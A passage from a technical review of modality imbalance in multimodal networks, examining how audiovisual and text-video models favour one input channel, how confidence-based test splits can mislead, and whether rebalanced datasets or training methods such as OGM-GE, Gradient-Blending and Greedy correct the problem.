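Other work also finds that early training is decisive. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) found that a temporary disturbance early in training can permanently impair how a network combines its sources. This happened even in deep linear networks, but not in shallow ones. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that the damage increases with depth. The order in which a network encounters its modalities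 can also matter. In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026), transformers trained on one modality before receiving a second needed much less variety in the second modality's data to learn from examples in their input, but the asymmetry reversed without the first stage of training.

In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) propose a different mechanism, located in the layers after fusion. A neuron in these layers can respond both to useful features of one modality and to noise from a second. Training can't remove the noise without also losing the useful features, and the noise cancels out what the second modality could have contributed. The researchers attribute this sharing of neurons to gradient descent tending to use few independent directions in its updates.

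They also derive a lower bound on the share of neurons that mix modalities, which they describe as growing quadratically with the number of modalities, $m$. But if all encoders produce the same number of features, the bound is $1 - 1/m$, which rises only from one half with two modalities to three quarters with four. The mechanism also seems to require hidden neurons after fusion, and the linear classifier in the gradient derivation has none. Both mechanisms could operate in a network with more layers after fusion, where noise would limit the weaker channel even if the remaining error were large.

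The optimiser can change the order of learning too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser that gives all directions of a weight update the same size. In two-layer linear networks, gradient descent learns the components of a task one after another, starting with the strongest. The simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes the weakest first. This suggests the long unimodal phase may not occur with every optimiser, although the researchers didn't test networks with separate audio and visual encoders.

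Learning everything at once isn't always an advantage. The researchers also trained networks on handwritten digits with one added bright pixel, whose position revealed the answer. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did and reached higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better because gradient descent learned the pixel first.

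## How do trained models perform on samples that need the weaker channel?

If joint training leaves the visual encoder poorly trained, a joint model should do badly on clips that are easier to recognise by sight than by sound. Xia and colleagues tested this on the test sets of VGG-Sound and Kinetics-Sound. They split each set by comparing two unimodal models, and counted a clip as visual-preferred if the visual model gave its true label a higher probability than the audio model did. They then scored joint and unimodal models on each part.

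### Scores on the two subsets

All the models used ResNet-18 encoders, and the baseline was ordinary late fusion. Three more joint models used training methods meant to reduce modality imbalance: OGM-GE (Peng et al.), Grad-Blending (Wang et al.), and Greedy (Wu et al.). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | VGG-Sound, all | Audio-preferred | Visual-preferred | Kinetics-Sound, all | Audio-preferred | Visual-preferred |
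|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.65 | 52.38 | 27.50 | 61.73 | 60.96 | 69.09 |
| OGM-GE | 50.89 | 53.43 | 35.63 | 64.57 | 63.20 | 74.44 |
| Grad-Blending | 51.47 | 53.73 | 35.87 | 66.00 | 64.34 | 73.82 |
| Greedy | 50.32 | 52.68 | 37.37 | 66.35 | 64.51 | 80.75 |
| Audio only | 41.25 | 45.39 | 10.86 | 51.52 | 54.32 | 31.23 |
| Vision only | 32.44 | 28.65 | 51.67 | 47.67 | 42.28 | 86.43 |

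On all of VGG-Sound, the vision-only model scores 16 points below the baseline, but on the visual-preferred clips it scores 24 points above it. Among the joint models, Greedy does best on those clips, closing about two fifths of the gap between the baseline and the vision-only model, but Grad-Blending has the best overall score.

The gaps are smaller on Kinetics-Sound, where the baseline trails the vision-only model by 17 points on visual-preferred clips and Greedy trails it by 6. All four joint models also do better on these clips than on the audio-preferred ones, so their weakness on visual-preferred clips appears only in comparison with the vision-only model.

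On audio-preferred clips, every joint model beats the audio-only model by about 7 to 10 points on both datasets. The frames presumably help even when the audio is more useful, so the joint models make some use of vision.

How much a joint model gains over sound alone depends on the audio model it is compared with. Chen and colleagues reported 48.8% on VGG-Sound for a ResNet-18 that receives only sound. Xia and colleagues' audio-only model scored 7.5 points lower, and their joint baseline scored about the same as Chen and colleagues' model. The setups differ; for example, Chen and colleagues trained on random five-second excerpts and tested on the full ten seconds. A better audio model would probably also move some clips from the visual-preferred subset to the audio-preferred one.

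### How many clips are in each subset

Xia and colleagues' table doesn't include the subset sizes, but one can work them out from the accuracies. If $s$ is the share of audio-preferred clips, the audio-only row for VGG-Sound gives

$$41.25 = 45.39\,s + 10.86\,(1 - s), \qquad s = \frac{41.25 - 10.86}{45.39 - 10.86} = 0.88$$

The other rows are not all consistent with this. On VGG-Sound, the values in the six rows range from 84% to 88%. On Kinetics-Sound, four rows are at 88% or 89%, the baseline is at 91%, and Grad-Blending is at 82%.

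Rounding is too small to explain these differences. The Grad-Blending row is very sensitive to errors because its two subset scores are less than 10 points apart. With a share of 88%, its overall accuracy would be 65.5%, not the published 66.0%. The same share would put the vision-only model at 31.4% on VGG-Sound, a full point below the published figure. Some of the numbers may be misprints, or the overall and subset scores may come from different runs.

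If the test set had all 15,446 clips, the visual-preferred subset would contain roughly 1,900 to 2,500 of them, and the standard error of an accuracy on it would be about one point. That is small compared with the 24-point gap, and small enough to distinguish Greedy from the baseline, but not OGM-GE from Grad-Blending. The 24-point gap on this subset corresponds to only 3% or 4% of all test clips.

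### How the split can flatter a unimodal model

A visual model's own confidence helps determine which clips count as visual-preferred, so a high score on them partly reflects how they were selected. Suppose two classifiers are each right on half of 800 clips, and their errors are independent. Clips that only one classifier gets right go to that classifier's subset, while clips that both get right and clips that both get wrong are each split equally between the subsets. Each classifier would then score about 75% on its own subset and 25% on the other's, even though both are right on half of the clips overall.

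| First classifier | Second classifier | Clips | Clips in the first's subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 200 | 100 |

The two classifiers are equally accurate on the full set, but the first is right on 300 of the 400 clips in the subset (75%) and the second is right on 100 (25%).

A simple joint model could accept the two classifiers' answer when they agree and pick one of their answers at random when they don't. It would be correct about half the time on both the full set and the subset, and on the subset it would trail the first classifier by 25 points. The gap on VGG-Sound is almost the same size. That is a coincidence, since the real accuracies are different, but selection alone can produce a gap this large.

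The effect also depends on the size of the subset. About 88% of VGG-Sound's test clips are audio-preferred. Even if these included every clip that the audio-only model gets right, the model's accuracy on them would be only 47%, about 6 points above its overall score. Accuracy could rise far more on a subset with 12% of the clips. The joint models' success on audio-preferred clips and failure on visual-preferred ones is therefore weaker evidence of visual neglect than it first appears.

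*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives some idea of how large such effects can be, using language-model benchmarks and filters that keep a question only if few models in a panel can solve it. These filters select in the opposite direction from the visual-preferred split, so a model's own vote can only lower its score on the remaining questions or leave it unchanged. On a programming benchmark, the loss averaged about 4 points with panels of eight models and at least 8 points with panels of four, while Xia and colleagues' split depends on just one model per channel.

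Li also scored the panel members on their answers to a different version of the prompts, not used in the selection. The loss with panels of eight then fell to 1.24 points. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a related effect, in which no model rose in the rankings when the filter used that model's own pretrained base.

### A control for the selection effect

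A researcher could fix this by training two audio and two visual models from different random starting weights, splitting the test set with the first pair, and scoring the second pair beside the joint models. If the second visual model also gets about 52% on VGG-Sound's visual-preferred clips, these clips are easier for that kind of network to classify from the visual input. If its accuracy falls toward its overall 32%, much of the original advantage came from chance in one training run.

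Nobody appears to have published this control for VGG-Sound or Kinetics-Sound. Li describes a comparable study of language models, which used models from half the developers to choose questions and then scored the other half's models on those questions.

Xia and colleagues may have come close to running the control, though they don't describe it as one. If the unimodal models in their table were trained in separate runs from the models used to make the split, the luck of a single run can't explain the 24-point gap. But they don't state whether the runs were separate.

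Even with a successful control, the gap on visual-preferred clips could come partly from wrong choices between the channels, not only from poor visual features. The joint model in the 800-clip example trails because it has no way to determine which classifier is right when they disagree, whereas the split uses the true label, which no model has at test time. A real joint network can learn some signs of an unreliable soundtrack, but it will sometimes rely on a misleading one even if its visual encoder is excellent.

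### What holds up without the control

Comparisons among the joint models are safer, since none of them was used to make the split. Greedy's accuracy on visual-preferred clips is 10 points higher than the baseline's on VGG-Sound and 12 points higher on Kinetics-Sound. Greedy is also slightly more accurate on audio-preferred clips, where simply relying more on vision should have lowered its accuracy. The baseline therefore missed visual-preferred clips that a joint network with the same kind of encoders could classify.

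Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, tested encoders on the whole VGG-Sound test set rather than a subset. Like Peng and colleagues, they froze the encoders after training and fitted a linear classifier to each. The encoders came from five kinds of joint training: three ways of fusing the features, plus OGM-GE and Grad-Blending. The visual encoders reached between 13% and 18% accuracy, compared with 23% for one trained alone. The audio encoders reached between 40% and 44%, compared with 45% for one trained alone.

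This test also avoids the problem of choosing between channels because each classifier receives features from only one encoder. It shows that the visual encoders learned less in joint training, including with two of the balancing methods. It doesn't measure how many clips the joint models misclassified as a result.

Du and colleagues found a similar loss on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, using ordinary frames and optical flow, a map of the movement between frames. Trained alone, the frame encoder reached 77% accuracy and the flow encoder 75%. After joint training, the frame encoder stayed above 73%, but the flow encoder reached only 8% to 65%, depending on the method. A channel can evidently fall far behind in joint training even when it is nearly as informative as the other.

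Joint training also has advantages that these tests don't measure. Du and colleagues found that in certain VGG-Sound classes, a joint model's accuracy exceeded the sum of the two unimodal accuracies. They attribute this to features that a network can learn only from both channels together. The choice of classes may make the joint model look better than it is, just as the split by confidence may do for the unimodal models.

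Another way to avoid selecting samples by model confidence is to use VGGSounder's human annotations of which labels are audible and which are visible, though models suggested many of the labels. Zverev and colleagues report vision-only scores for labels that are visible but not audible. They don't report joint audio-visual scores for the same labels, so the most useful comparison is missing. Anyone with the models' predictions could make that comparison using the existing annotations.

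Zverev and colleagues report how often a model is right with one channel but wrong with both, which they call modality confusion. One of their models was CAV-MAE, a pretrained audiovisual network that they fine-tuned separately for sound, vision and both. On the original VGG-Sound labels, the vision-only version was right on 45.6% of clips, and the joint version got about a tenth of those wrong (4.8% of all clips). The joint version also got 8% of the clips that the audio-only version had right wrong, so the rate was only slightly higher for vision.

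These percentages probably overstate the harm from adding a channel. Two vision-only versions trained from different random starting weights would also disagree on some clips, so the soundtrack may not account for the whole 4.8%. Zverev and colleagues don't report how often two such versions disagree.

### Removing the samples that text can solve

Intent detection is a similar test in which text is the dominant channel. The task is to identify a speaker's purpose, such as thanking, joking or taunting, from the words, voice and video. "I hate you too!" reads as criticism, but a playful tone can make it a joke. *Text Takes Over* (Mullick, Sharma et al., 2025) compared text-only and multimodal models on the MIntRec dataset and its larger successor, MIntRec2.0.

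Mistral-7B, a language model that received only the transcript, did best on both datasets. It scored 82.9% on MIntRec, while SDIF, the best multimodal model, scored 72.8%. Much of this difference is probably because Mistral-7B is far larger than SDIF's text encoder. BERT, a small text-only model, scored 70.8%, only 2 points below SDIF, which also used voice and video.

Mullick and colleagues then removed the samples that text could solve. They divided the data into five parts and trained BERT, the language model LLaMA-2-7B and a text-only version of SDIF on three of them. They used the fourth part to decide when to stop training and the fifth for predictions, and rotated the parts until every sample had a prediction from each model. If at least two of the three models were right, they removed the sample. They also dropped intents with few samples left, such as apologising and thanking, and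 retrained the models on the remaining data. On MIntRec, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Input | Helped to choose the samples | Original data (%) | Filtered data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Text | Yes | 70.8 | 16.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Text | Yes | 79.3 | 30.6 |
| SDIF | Text, voice, video | Yes, with text only | 72.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Text | No | 82.9 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Text | No | 72.4 | 35.2 |
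| MulT | Text, voice, video | No | 71.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | Text | No | 60.4 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | Text, six frames | No | 59.5 | 52.9 |

The smaller amount of data explains only part of the drop. With a random subset of the same size, BERT still reached 67.6%, SDIF 59.4% and Mistral-7B 72.2%.

We can test for the selection effect by looking at the models that took no part in the filtering, which a random subset doesn't let us do. This comparison is close to the control missing from the audiovisual experiment. The three models used for filtering lost 51 points on average, while the seven other models that Mullick and colleagues trained lost 47. The remaining samples are therefore much harder for other models too, although some of the seven are closely related to the three, such as LLaMA-2-13B and two multimodal models built on BERT.

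GPT-4o, which Mullick and colleagues prompted without further training, scored about the same with and without video frames on the original data. On the filtered data, the frames raised its accuracy by 8 points, but the test set has only 108 samples, so the gain is about nine correct answers. On the filtered version of MIntRec2.0, which has 891 samples, the frames raised its accuracy by 4.5 points. Selection may have contributed here too, because the filter removed samples that are easy for text models, and GPT-4o without frames is a text model.

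Text models may get a sample wrong because its label is wrong or its words are hard for them to interpret, even when the sample does not need voice or video. When human annotators checked a random part of MIntRec2.0, they judged text to be enough for 81% of the samples, but the filtering removed only 55%. Even if text was enough for every removed sample, it would also be enough for at least 57% of those that remained. A model can therefore score badly on the filtered data mainly because it is poor at interpreting text.

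## Does rebalancing the data correct the problem?

Removing samples that one channel can solve makes a test harder. Developers can also change the training data so that the dominant channel alone is not enough for most samples. Researchers have tried this by choosing different clips and by writing new labels for the same clips. In captioning and question answering, models trained on the new data rely more on the weaker channel. For audiovisual classification, nobody appears to have published a comparison that isolates the effect of rebalancing.

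### How Xia and colleagues built a balanced dataset

Xia and colleagues sorted clips with two pretrained models, a visual one called SlowFast, trained on the 400-class version of Kinetics (Kinetics-400), and an audio one called VGGish, trained on VGG-Sound. They merged concepts that have a class in both datasets into 30 categories, searched YouTube for matching videos, cut the videos into ten-second clips and ran both models on each clip. A clip qualified if at least one model was right. The team aimed for similar numbers of clips where both models were right, only the audio model was right, and only the visual model was right.

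With exact thirds, each channel alone would be enough for two thirds of the clips. The scheme excluded clips that neither model got right. This removes many mislabeled clips, but also clips that need both channels.

Instrument videos were easy to find and some human actions were not, so the team added clips from Kinetics-400 and VGG-Sound. They then measured the modality discrepancy of the whole collection and removed noisy clips and some that favoured the dominant channel. They give the result as 16,000 clips from YouTube, 10,000 from Kinetics-400 and 8,000 from VGG-Sound. (The project page by Xia and colleagues has a slightly higher total of 35,851, including 3,884 test clips.)

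The dataset is balanced as a whole, but according to its project page, balance is hard to guarantee within each category. The page's example of an audio-dominated clip is sneezing, and its example of a visual-dominated clip is writing on a board. If nearly all sneezing clips were audio-dominated and nearly all writing clips were visual-dominated, the totals would be even, but a network could still learn each class from one channel. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the encoders compete separately for each class, so an even total would not help the losing encoder.

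### Results on the balanced dataset

Xia and colleagues trained the same kinds of model as before on the new data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Audio-preferred | Visual-preferred | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 77.76 | 44.79 | 62.96 |
| Vision only | 36.79 | 67.58 | 49.82 |
| Baseline | 78.62 | 59.37 | 70.47 |
| Greedy | 72.46 | 71.41 | 72.01 |
| Grad-Blending | 79.49 | 61.89 | 72.04 |
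| OGM-GE | 78.92 | 63.59 | 72.27 |

On visual-preferred clips, Greedy is the only joint model that beats the vision-only model, which the baseline trails by 8 points. But on audio-preferred clips, Greedy scores 5 points below the audio-only model and 6 below the baseline. No joint model beats the matching unimodal model on both subsets. The tradeoff between subsets isn't visible in the overall scores, where the three balancing methods are within 0.3 points of each other.

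The baseline's deficit on visual-preferred clips was 24 points on VGG-Sound and 17 on Kinetics-Sound. The drop to 8 points can't be credited to rebalancing alone, because the classes and the test clips changed along with the training data. The visual-preferred subset also grew from about an eighth of the test set to more than two fifths, which limits how much the selection effect can inflate a unimodal model's score. Xia and colleagues don't report a fair comparison, which would train one network on a biased set and another on a balanced set, with the same classes and the same number of clips, and test both on the same clips.

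### Sound is still ahead

The same calculation used for the original datasets gives 55% to 58% across the six rows, so about 57% of the test clips are still audio-preferred. That is much closer to an even split than the 88% on Kinetics-Sound.

Sound is still the dominant modality for these networks, judging by the accuracies of the unimodal models. The audio-only model is 13 points ahead of the vision-only model on the balanced data, compared with 9 points on VGG-Sound and only 4 on Kinetics-Sound. The split and the accuracies can disagree because the split records which confidence is higher for each clip, while accuracy depends on whether a model gets the clip right. The audio model is right on 45% of the visual-preferred clips, and the visual model is right on 37% of the audio-preferred ones.

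One possible reason is that SlowFast, which helped choose the clips, analyses movement, so some clips chosen for their visual content may be of little use to a small image network.

### What happens at higher thresholds

Xia and colleagues also split the test clips by how far apart the two confidences were, with thresholds of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. At a threshold of 0, OGM-GE beat the audio-only model on audio-dominated clips, and Greedy beat the vision-only model on visual-dominated clips. As the threshold rose, the unimodal models overtook the balancing methods, and at 0.4 the audio-only model beat all of them on audio-dominated clips.

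Their explanation is that clips with a large discrepancy contain more noise in one channel, which misleads the joint model. But selecting clips by discrepancy would produce the same trend even without this noise. A discrepancy above 0.4 in favour of sound requires audio confidence above 0.4 and visual confidence below 0.6. Raising the threshold therefore keeps the clips that an audio model learned well and a visual model didn't, and on those clips a joint network can hardly do better than an audio model. One could test the noise explanation by replacing the frames with frames from other clips. If the joint model is wrong with the real frames but usually right with the replacements, the real frames probably misled it.

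### Ten classes without an overall favourite

MM-Debiased is a smaller balanced dataset, with 11,368 training clips and 1,472 test clips. Wei, Feng and colleagues introduced it in *Enhancing Multi-modal Cooperation via Fine-grained Modality Valuation* (2023), an earlier version of their work on Shapley scores for single clips. To build it, they trained audio and visual networks on VGG-Sound and Kinetics-400 and recorded each clip's average confidence. They then selected clips from ten classes, such as playing the cello, bowling and motorcycling, so that total audio confidence was close to total visual confidence.

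Equal totals still allow large differences between clips. The totals are the same whether 1,000 clips all have confidences of 0.6 and 0.6, or 500 have 0.9 and 0.3 and the other 500 have the reverse. Wei and colleagues wanted differences between clips to remain because they suspected that most balancing methods correct only a dataset-wide preference. The table gives each method's gain over ordinary late fusion. PMR and AGM are two more methods that adjust each channel's gradients, and the last two rows are Wei and colleagues' own methods.

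| Method | Kinetics-Sound (points) | MM-Debiased (points) | MM-Debiased (clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGM-GE | +1.00 | −0.14 | −2 |
| Greedy | +0.07 | −0.14 | −2 |
| PMR | +0.93 | −0.34 | −5 |
| AGM | +1.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-Blending | +3.94 | +0.95 | +14 |
| Resampling by dataset average | +4.35 | +1.09 | +16 |
| Resampling by clip | +4.62 | +1.49 | +22 |

OGM-GE, PMR and AGM lose their advantage, and Greedy had almost no advantage to begin with. The losses are too small to count as harm. Wei and colleagues even report two figures for their clip-by-clip method on this dataset, 84.71% and 84.31%, a difference of six clips. Their explanation is also incomplete, because resampling by the dataset average, which ignores differences between individual clips, still classified 16 more clips correctly.

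A later test on the dataset of Xia and colleagues gave a different ranking. *BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods under common settings, and 16 beat the baseline of 73.3%. AGM came first, with a gain of 2.2 points, while the clip-by-clip method of Wei and colleagues gained only 0.2. Gains on this dataset were smaller than on CREMA-D, where the largest was 14.5 points. This fits the idea that balancing methods have less to correct in balanced data, but the largest gain on the heavily biased VGG-Sound was only 3.5 points, so bias can't be the only factor.

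### The same videos with new captions

Ishikawa and colleagues ran the most direct test with sound and video, changing the captions but keeping the same videos and the same model, LAVCap. LAVCap was originally trained on AudioCaps, whose captions describe sounds. To make AudioVisualCaps, the researchers added a visual description of each clip, generated by the image-captioning model BLIP-2. In the test set, a language model merged the two descriptions into one caption, and people checked the result. The merged captions average 17 words, compared with 10 in AudioCaps.

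In the training set, the two descriptions remained separate. LAVCap reached a CIDEr score of 0.392 on the new test captions when the researchers picked one description at random each time, and 0.665 when they joined the two with "and". When trained on AudioCaps, it scored 0.204. Because the random and joined versions contain the same descriptions, much of the improvement comes from a format that resembles the test captions rather than from better use of the picture.

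Ishikawa and colleagues then corrupted one channel at a time. Each column below gives the CIDEr scores of a model trained and tested on one dataset. The brackets show each score as a percentage of the model's score on intact input.

| Input | AudioCaps | AudioVisualCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels intact | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| White image | 0.674 (84%) | 0.018 (3%) |
| Random-noise image | 0.697 (87%) | 0.020 (3%) |
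| Picture from another clip | 0.566 (70%) | 0.049 (7%) |
| Silence | 0.333 (41%) | 0.141 (21%) |
| Gaussian noise as sound | 0.226 (28%) | 0.136 (20%) |
| Sound from another clip | 0.140 (17%) | 0.137 (21%) |

The retrained model depends on the picture, and its performance now drops more without the picture than without the sound. Ishikawa and colleagues call the new results symmetric and conclude that the bias has decreased, but the imbalance may have reversed.

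The retrained model also did not become more robust. Some loss is unavoidable when the image is blank, since the new captions mention things that only the picture shows, but a model that could still describe the sound should keep part of its score. The model trained on AudioCaps, which relies mainly on sound, scored 0.204 on these captions, while the retrained model scored 0.018 with a blank image. The retrained model seems no longer able to write a useful caption from sound alone, perhaps because its training included no blank images.

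Both the training captions and the test captions changed between the two columns, so the table can't show how much of the shift comes from training. Measuring that would require scoring the AudioCaps model on the new captions with the picture blanked, and Ishikawa and colleagues don't report that test. BLIP-2 also supplied the visual descriptions for both training and testing, so part of the clean score may reflect how well LAVCap imitates BLIP-2.

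### A test with the missing controls

An older experiment with pictures and questions did hold the test and the amount of data constant. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) wanted to stop models from guessing answers from the wording of a question. They showed workers a question with 24 pictures similar to the original and asked them to choose one that would change the answer. For a question about who is wearing glasses, a picture of a man wearing them might be paired with a picture of a woman wearing them. The workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, which can happen when a question asks the color of a banana and all the similar pictures show yellow ones.

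The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced questions.

| Model | Original training data | Balanced data, similar size | Balanced data, about twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| LSTM with image features | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| Hierarchical co-attention | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| Compact bilinear pooling | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

At a similar size, balanced training data raised the accuracy of the three models that used images by 1.6 to 1.9 points. The question-only model gained less than 0.1, so the improvement must have come from the images. Doubling the data added another 2.4 to 3.1 points. Most of the total gain of 4 to 5 points therefore came from having more data, but without the balanced set of similar size, one might credit all of it to balance.

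Liu, Dong and Zhang (2024), in *Tackling Data Bias in MUSIC-AVQA*, applied a similar idea to questions about music videos. When the question was whether the sound came from the instrument in the video, the answer was "yes" about 90% of the time. They made 794 counterexamples by replacing the soundtrack with music from another instrument, half the time from the same family, such as strings. Answering this question takes both the picture and the sound, so Xia and colleagues' sorting leaves out clips like these. Balancing the answers to other questions doesn't guarantee that they need both, though. "Is the performance indoors or outdoors?" can have equally common answers and still need only the picture.

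### Objections to rebalancing

A model that selects clips also passes on its own weaknesses to the dataset. SlowFast and VGGish had been trained on Kinetics-400 and VGG-Sound, so which clips they recognise depends on the datasets whose bias the new one should avoid. Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* found that strong filters pushed all models' scores on two sentence-pair datasets to between 35% and 45%, a range in which a few examples can change the ranking. Xia and colleagues partly answer this objection by measuring the discrepancy again after collection. Goyal and colleagues let people make the final choice, although a network proposed the 24 pictures.

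In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) raise a more basic objection, based on text data. They argue that too little balancing leaves shortcuts in the data, while too much removes what a model should learn. If a developer deleted every clip that can be solved from one channel alone, only clips that need both would remain, as in the XOR example. Deleting everything that a joint model can solve would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that models need default assumptions, and in this setting a bark usually means a dog. They accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and improves generalisation. Xia and colleagues deliberately kept clips for which either channel is enough, so their dataset is far from the extreme described above.

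Rebalancing usually also changes the task. VGG-Sound has 309 classes, while the two balanced audiovisual datasets have 30 and 10. When Mullick and colleagues filtered the smaller of their intent datasets, only 14 intents and 290 training samples remained. A lower score may then be due only to the lack of data. *When More is Less* (2023) found this effect in medical data from several hospitals. Balancing disease prevalence between two hospitals often helped but sometimes didn't, and it helped more consistently when the amount of data was held fixed. *Improving Multimodal Learning Balance and Sufficiency through Data Remixing* (Ma, Chen and Deng, 2025) avoids discarding samples by using each one to train whichever channel is weaker on it.

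"Balanced" can also mean that each type of source supplies the same amount of data. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) describes a training mixture with a billion output tokens each from audio, image, video and text-only sources. Equal amounts stop one source from crowding out the others, but a question about a video may still be answerable without its soundtrack.

New data may also come too late to correct a bias the model has inherited. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* compared InternOmni, which accepts sound, with the vision-language model it was built from. About 71% of the audio-related tokens in InternOmni's output were also the base model's top prediction when it received only the picture. This suggests that InternOmni inherited its bias toward vision, though it doesn't show whether balanced audio data would have corrected it.

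### If real clips are not balanced

A model that does well on balanced data isn't necessarily the best one to use. In Xia and colleagues' results, Greedy beats the baseline by 12 points on visual-preferred clips but loses by 6 on audio-preferred ones. If those subset scores stayed the same, the two models would tie when 66% of the clips were audio-preferred. At 88%, the share in Kinetics-Sound, the baseline would score 76% and Greedy 72%.

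When one channel is more informative, equal reliance on both isn't a sensible goal either. Xu and colleagues tuned two balancing methods on CREMA-D and found that accuracy rose as the imbalance fell, but only up to a point. The settings with the least imbalance did worse than the best ones, and sometimes worse than the baseline.

A balanced test set is still useful to a developer whose clips mostly favour sound, because it contains enough visual-preferred clips to score them reliably. The developer can then weight the two subset scores by the proportions of each clip type expected in use. If those proportions are unknown or likely to change, Greedy may be the safer choice, since its two scores differ by 1 point, while the baseline's differ by 19.

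## Can a different training method make up for biased data?

Balanced data are hard to collect, so most researchers have kept the dataset and changed how the network learns from it. Of four influential methods published between 2019 and 2023, one reweights the losses, one scales the gradients, one adds training steps for the slower channel, and one repeats selected inputs. Newer methods outperform them on several datasets but mostly reuse the same ideas.

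### Weighting losses by overfitting

Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting for the weakness of joint training. On Kinetics, the audio model overfitted most and the visual model least, so no single training schedule suited both. Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each encoder its own classifier beside the shared one and adds up three losses:

$$L = w_a L_a + w_v L_v + w_{av} L_{av}$$

To set the weights, the developer trains an audio, a visual and a joint network for some epochs. For each network, $G$ is how much the loss on held-out clips falls, and $O$ is how much the gap between the held-out loss and the training loss grows. Each weight is proportional to $G/O^2$. Suppose $G$ is 0.6 and $O$ is 0.2 for vision, while both are 0.4 for sound and for the joint network. The ratios are 15, 2.5 and 2.5, so the weights, scaled to add up to one, are 0.75 for vision and 0.125 for each of the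 other two. This rule gives the least overfitting per unit of progress, provided that the three losses overfit in unrelated ways.

Using separate losses helps, beyond any benefit from weighting them. In ordinary late fusion, once the soundtrack predicts the label, the visual encoder has little error left to learn from. The visual loss $L_v$ depends only on the visual prediction, so it stays large until the visual encoder improves.

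Ordinary joint training reached 71.7% on Kinetics, below the 72.6% of a visual-only network. Gradient-Blending reached 74.7% with weights set once and 75.8% with weights updated during training. In the example above, it gives vision six times the weight of sound rather than trying to make the channels equal.

### Slowing the dominant encoder

OGM-GE, by Peng and colleagues, needs no extra classifiers. In late fusion the class scores are a sum of an audio part and a visual part, so one can apply softmax to each part separately and read off its probability for the true label. Let $\rho^a$ be the audio total over a batch of clips divided by the visual total. The audio encoder's gradient $g^a$ is then multiplied by

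$$k^a = \begin{cases} 1 - \tanh(\alpha \rho^a) & \text{if } \rho^a > 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the update is $\theta^a \leftarrow \theta^a - \eta\,(k^a g^a + h)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is random noise. The same rule applies to vision with the ratio inverted.

Suppose the average probability of the true label is 0.6 from sound and 0.3 from vision, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Then $\rho^a$ is 2, $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76, and the audio encoder's gradient shrinks to 24% of its size. The visual gradient doesn't change at this step. The visual encoder benefits later, because slower progress on sound leaves more of the shared error to learn from. With the same $\alpha$, the audio gradient's scaling factor drops abruptly from 1 to 0.54 as soon as sound is slightly ahead.

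OGM-GE adds noise because damping a gradient also reduces its random variation from batch to batch, which Peng and colleagues credit with helping networks generalise. Noise alone produced most of the gain on both datasets. On CREMA-D, the full method raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.9%, while damping alone reached 59.0% and noise alone reached 60.2%. On VGG-Sound, noise alone gave 1.2 of the 1.5 points gained. A higher score from OGM-GE is therefore weak evidence that imbalance was the problem.

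On CREMA-D, the gain was 4.9 points with Adam, about half the gain with ordinary gradient descent. Adam's rescaling of updates may cancel some of the damping.

### Balancing learning speeds

In the networks that Wu and colleagues studied, the visual prediction can improve because the visual branch learns from the frames, or because the fusion modules between the branches bring in more from the soundtrack. To compare the two, the researchers measure the size of each update relative to the weights, $\mu = \lVert G \rVert^2 / \lVert \theta \rVert^2$, where $G$ is now the gradient. The learning speed of sound given vision is

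$$s(a \mid v) = \log \frac{\sum \mu(\theta'_v)}{\sum \mu(\theta_v)}$$

where $\theta_v$ are the weights of the visual branch, $\theta'_v$ are those of the fusion modules that feed it, and the sums run over all steps so far. The speed of vision given sound has the same form. If $s(a \mid v)$ exceeds $s(v \mid a)$ by more than a set tolerance, the network takes several rebalancing steps (five in the experiments). During these steps, the fusion modules send the visual branch averages over recent clips instead of information about the current soundtrack, so it has to learn from the frames.

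The method helped most on the digit images with misleading colours, where it raised accuracy from 45% to 91%, still short of the 99% possible from the grey image alone. On 3D objects the gain was 1.3 points, and choosing the type of each step at random gave the same result. On hand gestures the gains were about half a point, in most cases smaller than the variation between runs. None of the three datasets contained sound.

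### Repeating the weaker input

The other three methods treat every clip in a batch alike. Wei and colleagues instead use their Shapley scores for single clips. After a few ordinary epochs, they score every training clip at the start of each epoch. If modality $i$ has a score $\phi^i$ below 1, the network trains on that input again, with zeros in place of the other channel, and the number of repeats is

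$$s(x^i) = f_s(1 - \phi^i)$$

where $f_s$ is an increasing function. If a barking-dog clip has a visual score of 0.5, for instance, its frames come up again without the soundtrack. A cheaper version scores a fifth of the clips and repeats the weaker channel for randomly chosen clips.

A low visual score can also mean that the dog is behind a closed door. In that case, the method keeps training the visual encoder on a door labelled "dog barking". The encoder can only memorise the example or learn to associate doors with barking.

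### Later methods and AIM

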